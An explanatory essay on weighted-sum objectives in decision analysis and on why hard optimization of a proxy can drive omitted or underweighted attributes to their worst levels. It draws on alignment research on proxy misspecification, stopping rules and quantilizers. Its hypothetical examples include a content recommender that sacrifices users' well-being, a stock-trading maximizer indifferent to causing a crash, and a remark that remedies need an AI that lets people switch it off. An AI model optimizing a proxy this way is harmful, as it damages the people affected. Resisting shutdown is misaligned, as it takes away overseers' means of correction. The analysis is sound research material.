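# Weighted sums and hard limits as objectives for powerful optimizers

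## What is an additive value function, and what does compensation mean?

An additive value function is a formula for comparing options that are better in some respects and worse in others. The user scores each option in every respect that matters, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The option with the highest total ranks first. Decision analysts, who help governments and firms make such choices, mostly apply the formula to a short list, such as five offices for rent or three plans for a river. It can also serve as the objective of an optimizer, a procedure, now usually a computer program, that searches a large set of possible plans for the one with the highest score. In both uses, a big enough gain in one respect compensates for a loss in another. Someone who accepts that trade-off between price and comfort may reject it for safety and want a limit that applies however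 large the gains elsewhere.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual for British officials, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), credits Benjamin Franklin with perhaps the earliest example. In 1772 he advised Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, estimate their weights, and strike out groups that balanced, such as one reason for and two against. The remaining reasons showed which side was stronger. The modern theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Its main advance on Franklin's method is to explain what the weights mean and when adding is legitimate.

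### The parts of the formula

An attribute is a measured quality that makes an option better or worse. Suppose a planner has 100 units of water to divide between a town and a river. Two attributes matter, water supply (w) and river health (r), both on a scale from 0 to 100. Each unit sent to the town raises w by one, and each unit left in the river raises r by one.

Raw measurements are often a poor measure of value, so analysts convert them to scores with a single-attribute value function. This is a curve, v_i, that turns the level x_i of attribute i into a number, by convention 0 at the worst level under consideration and 100 at the best. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis response service, where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but raising it from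 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To draw such a curve, the analyst asks which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then repeats the question for each half.

The additive value function combines the curves:

V = k_1 v_1(x_1) + k_2 v_2(x_2) + … + k_n v_n(x_n), or V = sum of k_i v_i(x_i).

Each k_i is a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so V also runs from 0 to 100. The function is additive because it combines the attributes by a plain sum. The individual curves may bend as much as the user's preferences require, so an additive function need not be linear. The planner's function is linear because both curves are straight lines, and the stakeholders' answers give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so V = 0.6w + 0.4r. The planner has three plans to compare.

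| Plan | Water supply w | River health r | V = 0.6w + 0.4r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 51 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Plan B has the highest total. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, only differences between totals are meaningful. We can say that C's lead over A is twice B's lead over C, but not that B is two per cent better than C.

### Why a weight needs a range

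The weights 0.6 and 0.4 compare the value of raising water supply from its worst level to its best with the value of doing the same for river health. Analysts regard it as an error to read them as "water supply is more important than river health", and the standard method for finding weights, swing weighting, is designed to prevent that error. The analyst asks the stakeholders to imagine an option at its worst level on every attribute and pick the one attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing from worst to best scores 100. The stakeholders rate every other swing against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. If the planner's stakeholders rate the full swing in water supply at 100 and the one in river health at 67, the weights round to 0.6 and 0.4.

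A weight therefore applies to a swing between two stated levels of an attribute. The Department for Communities and Local Government illustrates this with the price of cars. A buyer may hardly care about price if the shortlisted cars differ by £200, and should then give it a low weight, but the same buyer with the same attitude to money should give it a higher weight if they differ by £2,000. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's handbook on appraisal, gives the example of car safety. Any family would call safety highly important, but its weight should be low if all the cars under review are about equally safe, because safety then barely distinguishes them.

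In the planner's example, changing a scale without adjusting the weights can change which option wins. Suppose an assistant notices that river health on the short list only varies between 45 and 60, and rescales it so that a level of 40 scores 0 and a level of 60 scores 100. Each unit of river health is now worth five points, so to express the same preferences, the weight on river health has to fall from 0.4 to about 0.12 and the weight on water has to rise from 0.6 to about 0.88. If the assistant keeps the old weights because "the importance has not changed", the totals become 64 for A, 43 for B and 50 for C. B, the original winner, now comes last even though nobody's preferences have changed.

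People do make this mistake. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of eliciting weights in experiments and found that when participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the attribute's range, although the theory requires this. *Multi-Attribute Value Theory (MAVT)*, a guidance page from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, warns that users in environmental policy also tend to set weights by relative importance, whatever the units or the range. Weights therefore apply only to the ranges used to elicit them. For example, weights elicited for river health between 45 and 60 reflect what people think about that interval and give no information about a river at 10.

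### When adding is legitimate

If two options have the same level on some attribute, its term cancels when their totals are compared. An additive value function therefore makes the strong assumption that whatever two options have in common cannot affect the choice between them. This assumption is called mutual preferential independence. It holds when, for every group of attributes, preferences over that group do not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed.

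A sum clearly requires independence. More surprisingly, independence is also sufficient when there are three or more attributes and some technical conditions, such as continuity, hold. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions has an additive value function. This result goes back to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, turned the theory into procedures for finding the curves and weights.

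Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give an example in which the condition fails. They describe a meal by two attributes, main course and wine. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so red would have to score higher than white with beef but lower with fish. An additive value function gives each wine the same score whatever the main course, so it can't represent these preferences, whatever the weights.

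In a workshop, the failure usually shows up when a stakeholder declines to say how good a level is because "it depends" on something else. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners never to ignore those words. Analysts commonly fix the problem in one of two ways. They can merge the dependent attributes into one, such as how well the wine suits the food. Or, as the Department for Communities and Local Government advises, they can reject every option that falls below a minimum acceptable level on some attribute. Among the remaining options, preferences on the other attributes usually no longer depend on that one. Hard limits are therefore already part of ordinary practice with weighted sums, partly because they help remove dependence that would make the sum invalid.

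The planner has only two attributes, and in that case independence is not enough to guarantee an additive value function. Smith and Dyer (2021) note in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that two attributes must also meet the "corresponding tradeoffs" condition, which requires exchanges between them to fit together consistently across the whole range. The function V = 0.6w + 0.4r meets it trivially because w and r trade off at the same rate everywhere.

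Even where independence holds, an analyst who asks careless questions can end up with the wrong sum. Smith and Dyer give an example in which a person values a life by multiplying quality of health q, the square root of the life's length in years, and a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive value function exists, with ln q as the curve for health. If the analyst asks which health level lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the correct halfway point on the logarithmic curve is about 0.45. An analyst who records 0.6, and treats the other attributes the same way, adds quantities that should have been multiplied and may rank options wrongly.

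This person values a gain in health more when a long life lies ahead, but the usual questions, which cover one attribute at a time, rely on the assumption that a gain is worth the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. Smith and Dyer call this second assumption difference independence and recommend checking it separately. The careful procedure, in which the person is asked to make explicit trades between attributes, would avoid the problem, but they say almost nobody uses it.

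### Compensation and its opposite

Compensation means making up for a bad level on one attribute with a good level on another. Keeney (2002), in *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing an office. He judges that a rise from 70 to 78 per cent in the share of his clients living nearby would compensate for five extra minutes of commuting, and he would pay roughly $250 more a month for an office with telephone and fax than for one with no facilities.

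The trade-off rate is the amount of one attribute that a person accepts in exchange for one unit of another at a given point. In an additive value function, it equals the ratio of the two weights, each multiplied by the slope of its curve at that point. If the curves bend, the rate changes with the levels of the attributes. For the planner, it is always 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 units of river health for each unit of water supply. Twenty more units of water therefore make up for thirty fewer units of river health, whether the river drops from 90 to 60 or from 30 to 0. The formula subtracts 12 points for either drop, even though the second destroys the river.

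Few people would object to compensation when choosing a toaster. In the manual of the Department for Communities and Local Government, the fictional Jones family compares seven toasters on six attributes. The winner scores 70 points, against 61 for the runner-up, even though it has the worst possible score on drawbacks and no warming rack. Its low price, adjustable slot and even toasting make up for both weaknesses.

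Before scoring anything, though, the family ruled out every toaster that fell below the top two grades for evenness. This requirement is a floor, a minimum level on an attribute that an option must reach to be allowed. A toaster that burned one side of the bread was excluded even if it was cheap and had a warming rack. A floor is the simplest non-compensatory rule, meaning a decision rule under which some losses cannot be offset by gains elsewhere, however large.

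### From a short list to an open search

The feasible set contains every possible option. For the planner, these are all pairs of nonnegative w and r that add up to at most 100. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. For example, if a plan wastes ten units of water, an otherwise identical plan that uses them dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible options that no other feasible option dominates, so no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Here the frontier is the line w + r = 100, and A, B and C all lie on it.

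Dominance requires no weights, but it seldom identifies a single best option because, as Keeney and Raiffa observe, there is often no option that beats all the others on every objective. Choosing among the options on the frontier requires another rule, and analysts have good reasons to use a weighted sum.

One reason to use an additive value function is that it requires few judgements. Six attributes with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to judge one by one. An additive value function needs only 23 judgements, three for the intermediate points on each attribute's curve and five to compare swings between attributes. It then ranks every combination, including options nobody had thought of during the questioning. Smith and Dyer cite an example in which analysts for the US Air Force used this approach to evaluate 43 concepts for future systems on 134 attributes.

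The additive form is also transparent. Anyone can see how much each attribute contributed to a total, dispute a weight, and see how the ranking changes. Models that let attributes interact are harder to build and explain. An early study of blood bank stocks had only two attributes, but because they were not independent, it needed an equation that the Department for Communities and Local Government thought most non-specialists would not understand. The department was also unenthusiastic about non-compensatory methods, which in its view do little to separate options in real applications. That judgement is fair for the decisions it had in mind, where there are few options and the hopeless ones have already been removed. Whether stakeholders' preferences are actually additive is a separate, empirical question.

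People use the weighted sum between two rounds of human judgement, on options that somebody already thought reasonable. The consultant had rejected every location that failed certain requirements, which left five offices, and the Joneses had filtered their toasters. Under the Treasury supplement, the group also does a "sense check" of the ranking before anyone relies on it.

Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that optimization algorithms can also use a numerical model of preferences, and these algorithms handle far more complex cases than a choice among a few alternatives. The options are then policies, meaning plans or rules of action. They come from an open policy space, a large set that nobody has listed in advance. Strong optimization is a search of such a space thorough enough to find options at or near the true maximum of the stated objective. For the planner, it would mean considering every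 way of dividing the 100 units instead of only A, B and C, and the search could select a division other than those three.

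## Why does hard optimization of a weighted sum drive some attributes to their worst levels?

An optimizer that considers every way of dividing the 100 units sends all the water to the town and leaves the river dry. This plan, (100, 0) in the notation (w, r), scores 60, compared with 51 for B, the best plan on the short list. The search has worked correctly, since 60 is the highest value of V = 0.6w + 0.4r on the line w + r = 100. The short list hid this outcome only because none of its plans left the river dry.

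Each unit of water taken from the river adds one unit to the town's supply, so V gains 0.6 points for the town and loses 0.4 for the river. Because these rates are constant, the net gain of 0.2 is the same for the last unit as for the first, and the score rises until the river is dry. Mathematicians call this a corner solution. A linear function on a region with straight edges always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners here are the two ends of the planner's frontier, a dry river and a dry town.

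The effect is harsher with more attributes. Suppose ten attributes share one budget at equal cost, and the stakeholders give the first a weight of 0.11 and the other nine about 0.099 each. The optimizer spends the whole budget on the first, and the other nine fall to zero, even though the stakeholders value all ten almost equally.

### The shape of the frontier

Whether maximizing a weighted sum leads to a corner also depends on which plans hydrology and engineering allow. Suppose the frontier is the quarter circle w² + r² = 100², which bends outward. The first improvements to a dry river then require giving up very little supply. Starting from (100, 0), giving up half a unit of supply raises river health by about ten units. Further improvements require giving up more and more supply. The optimum is at about (83, 55), where river health falls by 1.5 units per unit of added supply, matching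 the trade-off rate in V.

When the frontier bends inward, compromises give poor results on both attributes. This could happen if a river needs a large flow before any fish return. On the curve √w + √r = 10, the town has to give up 19 units of supply to raise a dry river to a health of 1. The optimum is again the corner (100, 0). The frontier's rate of exchange still matches the 1.5 in V at (16, 36), but that point scores 24, the lowest value on the curve.

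| Frontier | Best plan under V | V at the best plan | V at the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, w + r = 100 | (100, 0) | 60 | 50 |
| Bends outward, w² + r² = 100² | (83, 55) | 72 | 71 |
| Bends inward, √w + √r = 10 | (100, 0) | 60 | 25 |

Raising the weight on river health can restore a dry river, but whether it produces a compromise depends on the shape of the frontier. On the quarter circle, the optimum moves smoothly along the arc as the weight rises. On the straight frontier, the town gets all 100 units until the river's weight reaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every plan on the line ties, and above 0.5 the river gets all 100 units and the town goes dry. On the inward curve, the even split never wins under any weights, because one of the corners always scores at least 50. A planner who wants a compromise on the straight or inward-curving frontier therefore has to add a limit or change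 the form of the objective, for instance by curving the value functions.

Straight edges are usual in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In a problem with finitely many situations and actions, these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Expected reward is a linear function on this polytope, so some optimal policy is always at a corner. That corner need not put any attribute at its worst level, since a polytope with many small faces can look much like the quarter circle, but the geometry does not rule out extremes in general.

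### How search magnifies errors in the weights

So far the weights have been right, but suppose the stakeholders' true weights are 0.45 for water and 0.55 for the river, and the analyst's questions produced 0.6 and 0.4. People who rate importance directly, without considering the range of each attribute, can easily be wrong by that much.

By the true weights, A is worth 51, C is worth 50 and B is worth 49.5. The analyst who picks B from the short list gets the worst of the three but loses only 1.5 points. Free search with the same wrong weights picks (100, 0), which is worth 45 by the true weights. The best plan, (0, 100), is worth 55, so the loss is 10 points.

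The weights have the same error in both cases. On the straight frontier, each unit of water moved from the river to the town lowers true value by 0.1 points but raises V by 0.2. The short list lets the planner move only 15 units in the wrong direction, from 40 to 55, while the open search allows 100 units. The total loss in true value is the loss per unit multiplied by the number of units moved.

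The effect of wrong weights also depends on the shape of the frontier. On the quarter circle, the wrong weights lead to (83, 55) and the right ones to about (63, 77), and the mistake loses 3.1 points. Because the curve bends outward, the optimum shifts gradually as the weights change, so a moderate error has a moderate effect. On a straight frontier, an analyst who records 0.51 for water when the truth is 0.49 gets a plan at the opposite extreme from the right one. If the true value function is linear, this loses only 2 points, because the two extremes are then almost equally good. If it is not linear, and people would regard a dry river as a disaster, this small error in the weight is enough to cause one.

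### Is the extreme plan a mistake?

The search can produce a dry river for three reasons, which call for different fixes. The objective may omit river health, perhaps because nobody measures it. It may include river health but give it the wrong weight. Or the weights may be correct, in which case a dry river is the outcome the stakeholders asked for.

Somebody who would truly give up the last 1.5 units of river health for one more unit of supply, at every level of both, should choose (100, 0) on the straight frontier. Anyone who calls that plan extreme is only disagreeing with that person's values. Analysts can check whether stakeholders hold these values by asking them to choose between (100, 0) and (50, 50). If they choose (50, 50), V does not represent their preferences, whatever they said in the weighting exercise. Most likely, the exercise covered a narrow range of levels, such as river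 health between 45 and 60, and the optimizer applied the resulting trade-off rate at zero. The rate was wrong there, even though it was right in the range the analyst asked about.

More careful questions can correct a trade-off rate, but they don't help with an attribute that nobody thought to include. The problem of omitted attributes has received the most thorough mathematical treatment.

### When the objective leaves an attribute out

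Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible level, and true value U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are feasible, so the robot cannot raise everything at once. The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot changes the world step by step within the feasible set, raising the proxy towards its maximum.

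By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been the maximum.

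This argument does not depend on the frontier's shape. An outward bend protects an attribute only if the objective includes it. On the quarter circle, a weight of 0.4 on river health kept the river at 55, but leaving river health out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which moves the optimum to (100, 0).

Theorem 1 does not show that anyone is worse off, since the missing attributes might matter little. Theorem 2 gives a condition for harm. For every u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u must be compact, which means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, any change to the world that goes far enough either exceeds the cost limit or makes things bad. If and only if this condition holds, optimization is guaranteed to eventually push true value down to u or below for every incomplete proxy and every u, provided that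 a missing attribute can fall far enough.

The condition holds, for example, when U and C are both sums over the attributes, extra units always have some minimum cost, and each attribute's *sensitivity* (the extra value from a little more of it divided by the extra cost) shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. So even when true value is additive, optimizing a proxy that omits one term of the sum can do unlimited damage.

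Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theory with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the unweighted sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure than well-being. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen for the proxy.

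A calculation with round numbers reproduces the pattern. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so true value, the sum of all four, is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through a state with all four at 5, where true value is 20, the highest possible. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, it is 10 at that point and can still rise. It peaks when those two are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers true value to 14.1. Someone who watched only the early part of this process would have concluded that the proxy was a good one.

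### Does the compactness condition capture the problem?

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong as a condition for harm.

Compactness is too weak a condition because the damage depends on how far the missing attribute can fall. In Neth's example, two attributes x and y count equally, neither can go below zero, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. This is a loss for somebody who started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for somebody who started at (2, 2), worth 4. The feasible set is compact in both cases, so compactness cannot explain the difference.

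The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function that has a lower bound, even though optimizing a proxy can also make things worse under those functions. If no state can be worth less than zero, then every state that satisfies the cost limit is worth at least zero, and this set of states extends to infinity because the condition ignores the attributes' own lowest levels.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximizes true value, at least one missing attribute is above its lowest level. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the proxy's optimum is not the true optimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some missing attribute is above its lowest level today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

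The planner's example shows how Minimal Balance and Actual Balance differ. Suppose V, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, is the true value function and the proxy counts only water supply. Minimal Balance fails on the straight frontier, because the best plan is (100, 0) even when the river is counted. It holds on the quarter circle, where the best plan is worth 72.1 and the proxy's choice, (100, 0), is worth 60. Whether Actual Balance also holds there depends on the starting point. It fails if the planner starts at (50, 50), worth 50, because moving to (100, 0) is a gain despite the dry river. It holds if the planner starts at (80, 60), worth 72, because even the best plan with a dry river, (100, 0), is worth 12 points less.

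Neth also uses the gap between the best plan and the proxy's choice to decide how much measurement is worth. On the quarter circle the gap is 12.1 points, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as 12.1 points to learn the true value function and maximize it.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Under Theorem 1, the search ends at states where the attributes missing from the objective are at their lowest, and Actual Balance adds that such states are worse than the present. But people can check Actual Balance without a numerical value function. They only need to decide whether any achievable water supply would make a dry river better than what they have now. Neither Theorem 1 nor Actual Balance determines how soon the damage arrives, since both concern the end point of the search and a real optimizer may stop well before it.

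### When every attribute is included

Including every attribute in the proxy does not solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about and differ from true value only in how they trade the attributes off. In the paper's simplest example, people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b.

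Their Theorem 6.1 applies whenever the feasible levels of the attributes are bounded. For any number η below the best achievable value, some tradeoff proxy pushes true value to η or lower in the limit of strong optimization if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point with true value η or less. This holds for any starting point and search method. So even the worst point on the frontier is the optimum of some objective that increases with every attribute. The proof constructs such an objective by drawing a surface that touches the feasible set only at the chosen point and treating that surface as a contour of an increasing function.

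If the planner on the straight frontier swaps the weights, putting 0.4 on water and 0.6 on the river, the search picks (0, 100), where V is 40, its lowest value on the line. The theorem also covers objectives other than weighted sums. On the inward curve, V is lowest at (16, 36), where it is 24. No weighted sum selects that point, but a suitably curved function that rises with both attributes does.

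Cross and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective has two attributes, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but please customers less. This tradeoff forms a curved frontier, and every point on it is optimal for some objective that increases with both attributes. That includes the end point, where the agent gives up satisfaction altogether to serve as many meals as possible. Training the agent on both attributes therefore doesn't guarantee a compromise between them.

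The theorem is partly reassuring. Optimizing a proxy that rises with every attribute leads to the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The worst point on that frontier is usually much better than the worst feasible state. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if the feasible set contains a point that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. Cross and colleagues give a rhombus as an example and concede that such shapes are not very natural.

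They also stress that the existence of a bad proxy does not mean training is likely to produce it. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of a given proxy can be made as large or small as one likes by changing the language used to measure simplicity. The question is more manageable for a weighted sum, because an analyst can repeat the weighting exercise, see how much the weights vary, and check whether the optimum changes over that range. On the straight frontier, the analyst only needs to check whether the weight on water could plausibly be on the other side of 0.5.

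### Restraining the search

One response to an objective that may be wrong is to keep it but optimize it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about true value. But the paper also proves that even with little information, some proxy improves on the starting point if the agent is penalized for moving away from a base policy. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

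The pessimistic result assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. An additive value function is nearly the opposite case, because a few weights and curves determine the value of every option, so the result is a poor guide to the planner's problem. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good proxy and a good strength of search exist, but it doesn't identify either.

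Karwowski and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop optimizing. They first tested how often optimizing a proxy too hard lowers the true reward, using small simulated environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. For each environment, they created a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, which gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of them, true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy intensified.

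The stopping rule requires a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward, which limits how wrong the proxy can be. The search stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below its steepest possible gain multiplied by the sine of that angle. If it continued, at least one true reward within the permitted angle would start to decline.

The same geometry applies to the planner. Suppose the search starts at (20, 20), with 60 units still unallocated, and climbs V by the steepest path. It goes straight to the frontier at (56, 44), then follows the frontier to the corner at (100, 0). V rises by 0.72 per unit of distance before the turn and by only 0.14 after it. Drawn as arrows on a graph, the weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.55) are 17 degrees apart. A planner who allows for an error of 17 degrees must stop once the gain per unit of distance drops below 0.21, which happens at (56,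 44). If the true weights are 0.45 and 0.55, this plan is worth 49.4, compared with 45 at the corner. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it is worth 51.2, which is 8.8 less than the corner.

In the experiments the rule prevented the decline every time, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. It also depends entirely on the angle of error the planner allows for. If that angle is less than about 11 degrees, the search still reaches the corner, because no weights that close to 0.6 and 0.4 favour the river. If the true error exceeds the limit, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

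Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two other remedies, updating the proxy and forbidding the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Under the second remedy, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. On the quarter circle, a planner at (50, 60) who must leave river health at 60 can raise supply to at most 80. But the robot has to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

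The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the robot might destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first revision. In that case the person's best move is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers a missing attribute only when doing so raises the proxy, and that it changes the world slowly compared with the intervals. If the person then always puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, true value rises at each step. If the two remedies are combined, so that the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and holds the others constant, the process converges to the true optimum, given a concave U and a convex C.

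Neth objects that this demands too much knowledge. To find the sensitivities, someone has to measure every attribute and its effect on true value in each new state, and a person who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He prefers that people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. For this they need only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, since harm may appear late or have an unrelated cause. The procedure also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

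Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed replacing the maximizer with a *q-quantilizer*, a program that picks at random from a set of good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximizer built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the top tenth.

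A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in a thousand of the plans that people propose would kill the river, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan at most one time in a hundred, however wrong its proxy score is.

All of this protection comes from the base distribution. Suppose past planners on the straight frontier gave the town between 40 and 60 units, with every amount equally likely. The top tenth by V then runs from 58 to 60 units, and the river keeps at least 40. If the base distribution instead spreads evenly over all plans from 0 to 100, the top tenth runs from 90 to 100, and the river keeps at most 10. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the underlying assumption by arguing that people may forget some failures when they write an objective, but should not forget the mistakes they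 often make themselves.

That is reasonable for a single decision in a familiar setting. The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row, because the factor of 1/q applies each time. With q = 0.1, a sequence of three decisions can become up to a thousand times as likely as under the base distribution.

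## Do stakeholders' preferences fit a weighted sum?

Stakeholders' preferences did not fit a weighted sum in several cases where analysts checked. *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques* (Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues, 2019) describes a Swiss case in which analysts asked employees of federal and cantonal authorities and environmental consultancies about the ideal physical state of a lake shore. The functions that best fitted their answers were strongly non-additive and in places not even concave.

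"Strongly non-additive" means that the value of improving one feature of the shore depended heavily on the state of the others. Most alternatives to the weighted sum are meant to favour balance, but non-additive preferences do not always favour it. A function is concave if a state halfway between two others is always worth at least the average of the two, so a concave function never penalizes balance. If a function is not concave, some halfway state is worth less than the average. In an invented example, animals need a long unbroken stretch of natural shore, so restoring half of it achieves very little.

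The participants were specialists judging a single thing, the quality of a shore, whose features may depend on each other much more than a town's water supply and a river's health do. The case shows that strong non-additivity occurs in practice, but one case can't show how common it is.

Most applied studies would not detect non-additive preferences, because they assume an additive function from the start. Reichert and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the method, the small number of questions it needs, the available software and the appeal of preferential independence. Analysts can often restore independence by choosing attributes well, but in a real decision process the stakeholders choose them. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to eradicate an invasive crayfish, explains that it used an additive function because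 a more general one would have required the expert to supply many more parameters.

### How to test for additivity

In a standard weighting exercise, stakeholders give one trade-off per pair of attributes, which is not enough to show whether a weighted sum fits their preferences. Haag and colleagues ask for several trade-offs between the same two attributes, each starting from different levels (*Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements*, 2019).

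The planner could do the same. Suppose that when water supply is at 40, a stakeholder would give up 3 units of river health for one more unit of supply if the river is at 60, but only 1 unit if it is at 20. In an additive function, this rate is the ratio of two slopes, each of which depends only on its own attribute, so lowering river health from 60 to 20 must divide the rate by three at every level of supply. If the stakeholder would give up 1.5 units when supply is at 80 and the river is at 60, an additive function can fit only if they would give up 0.5 units with the river at 20. An answer of 0.1 would rule out every additive function, whatever the shape of its curves.

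An answer of 0.4 would be harder to interpret, because few people can state such rates precisely. Haag and colleagues therefore treat each answer as uncertain, fit several candidate functions and use statistical inference to judge whether a non-additive one is needed. They applied the method to four experts' assessments of the ecological state of Swiss rivers and concluded that non-additive functions were worth considering. Four experts are enough to show that the method works, but too few to estimate how often preferences are non-additive.

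Experts may also disagree about how value changes with a single attribute. In *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Langhans and Lienert (2016) asked river specialists to value the length of shoreline per length of river. One specialist drew a straight line from the worst state to the best, while others drew curves.

### Energy planning on a university campus

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) examines how to supply Ruhr University Bochum with carbon-free energy in 2045, a decision with more varied interests. Twelve people gave eleven sets of preferences, because two answered jointly. They included students, staff, managers, energy experts and a climate campaigner. The eleven attributes ranged from investment costs to the number of trucks driving onto the campus.

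The interviewers described hypothetical energy systems that did well on some objectives and badly on others, and asked the stakeholders whether the systems were equally good, as an additive function implied. The stakeholders largely rejected these implications. Bergup and colleagues therefore combined the scores with a weighted power mean, which has an extra parameter, γ. At γ = 1 it is the ordinary weighted sum, and at lower values good scores make up less for bad ones. They set γ to 0.2 for every stakeholder, a rough estimate that they varied in sensitivity tests.

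Despite this result, an additive function can still represent these preferences, because a power mean with γ = 0.2 ranks options exactly as a weighted sum would if each score were first raised to the power 0.2. However, the curves in that additive function differ from the ones the stakeholders gave when they considered one attribute at a time. The same was true in Smith and Dyer's example of the person valuing health and length of life. But if someone fails the test with four trade-off rates, no additive function can represent their preferences, whatever curves it uses.

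Either kind of failure rules out V = 0.6w + 0.4r for the planner. The Bochum interviews also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that a given improvement in w or r is worth the same at any starting level. For most of the attributes whose value curves the interviewers elicited, most stakeholders valued an improvement more when performance was poor.

### Does the formula change the decision?

A wrong formula matters only if it leads to a different choice. *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Martin and Mazzotta, 2018) compares four methods that add up weighted terms but calculate the terms differently. Global scaling sets 0 and 100 at the worst and best possible levels of an attribute. Local scaling sets them at the worst and best levels among the options being compared. The analytic hierarchy process, in its simplest form, scores each option on an attribute by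 its share of the total across all the options. Compromise programming measures how far each option is from an ideal point and penalizes large shortfalls more than proportionally.

They first tried the methods on an invented problem with four options and four equally weighted attributes. The table gives the scores under global scaling and each option's rank under each method.

| Option | Scores on the four attributes | Global scaling | Local scaling | Analytic hierarchy process | Compromise programming |
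|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 75, 75, 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 74, 30, 15, 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
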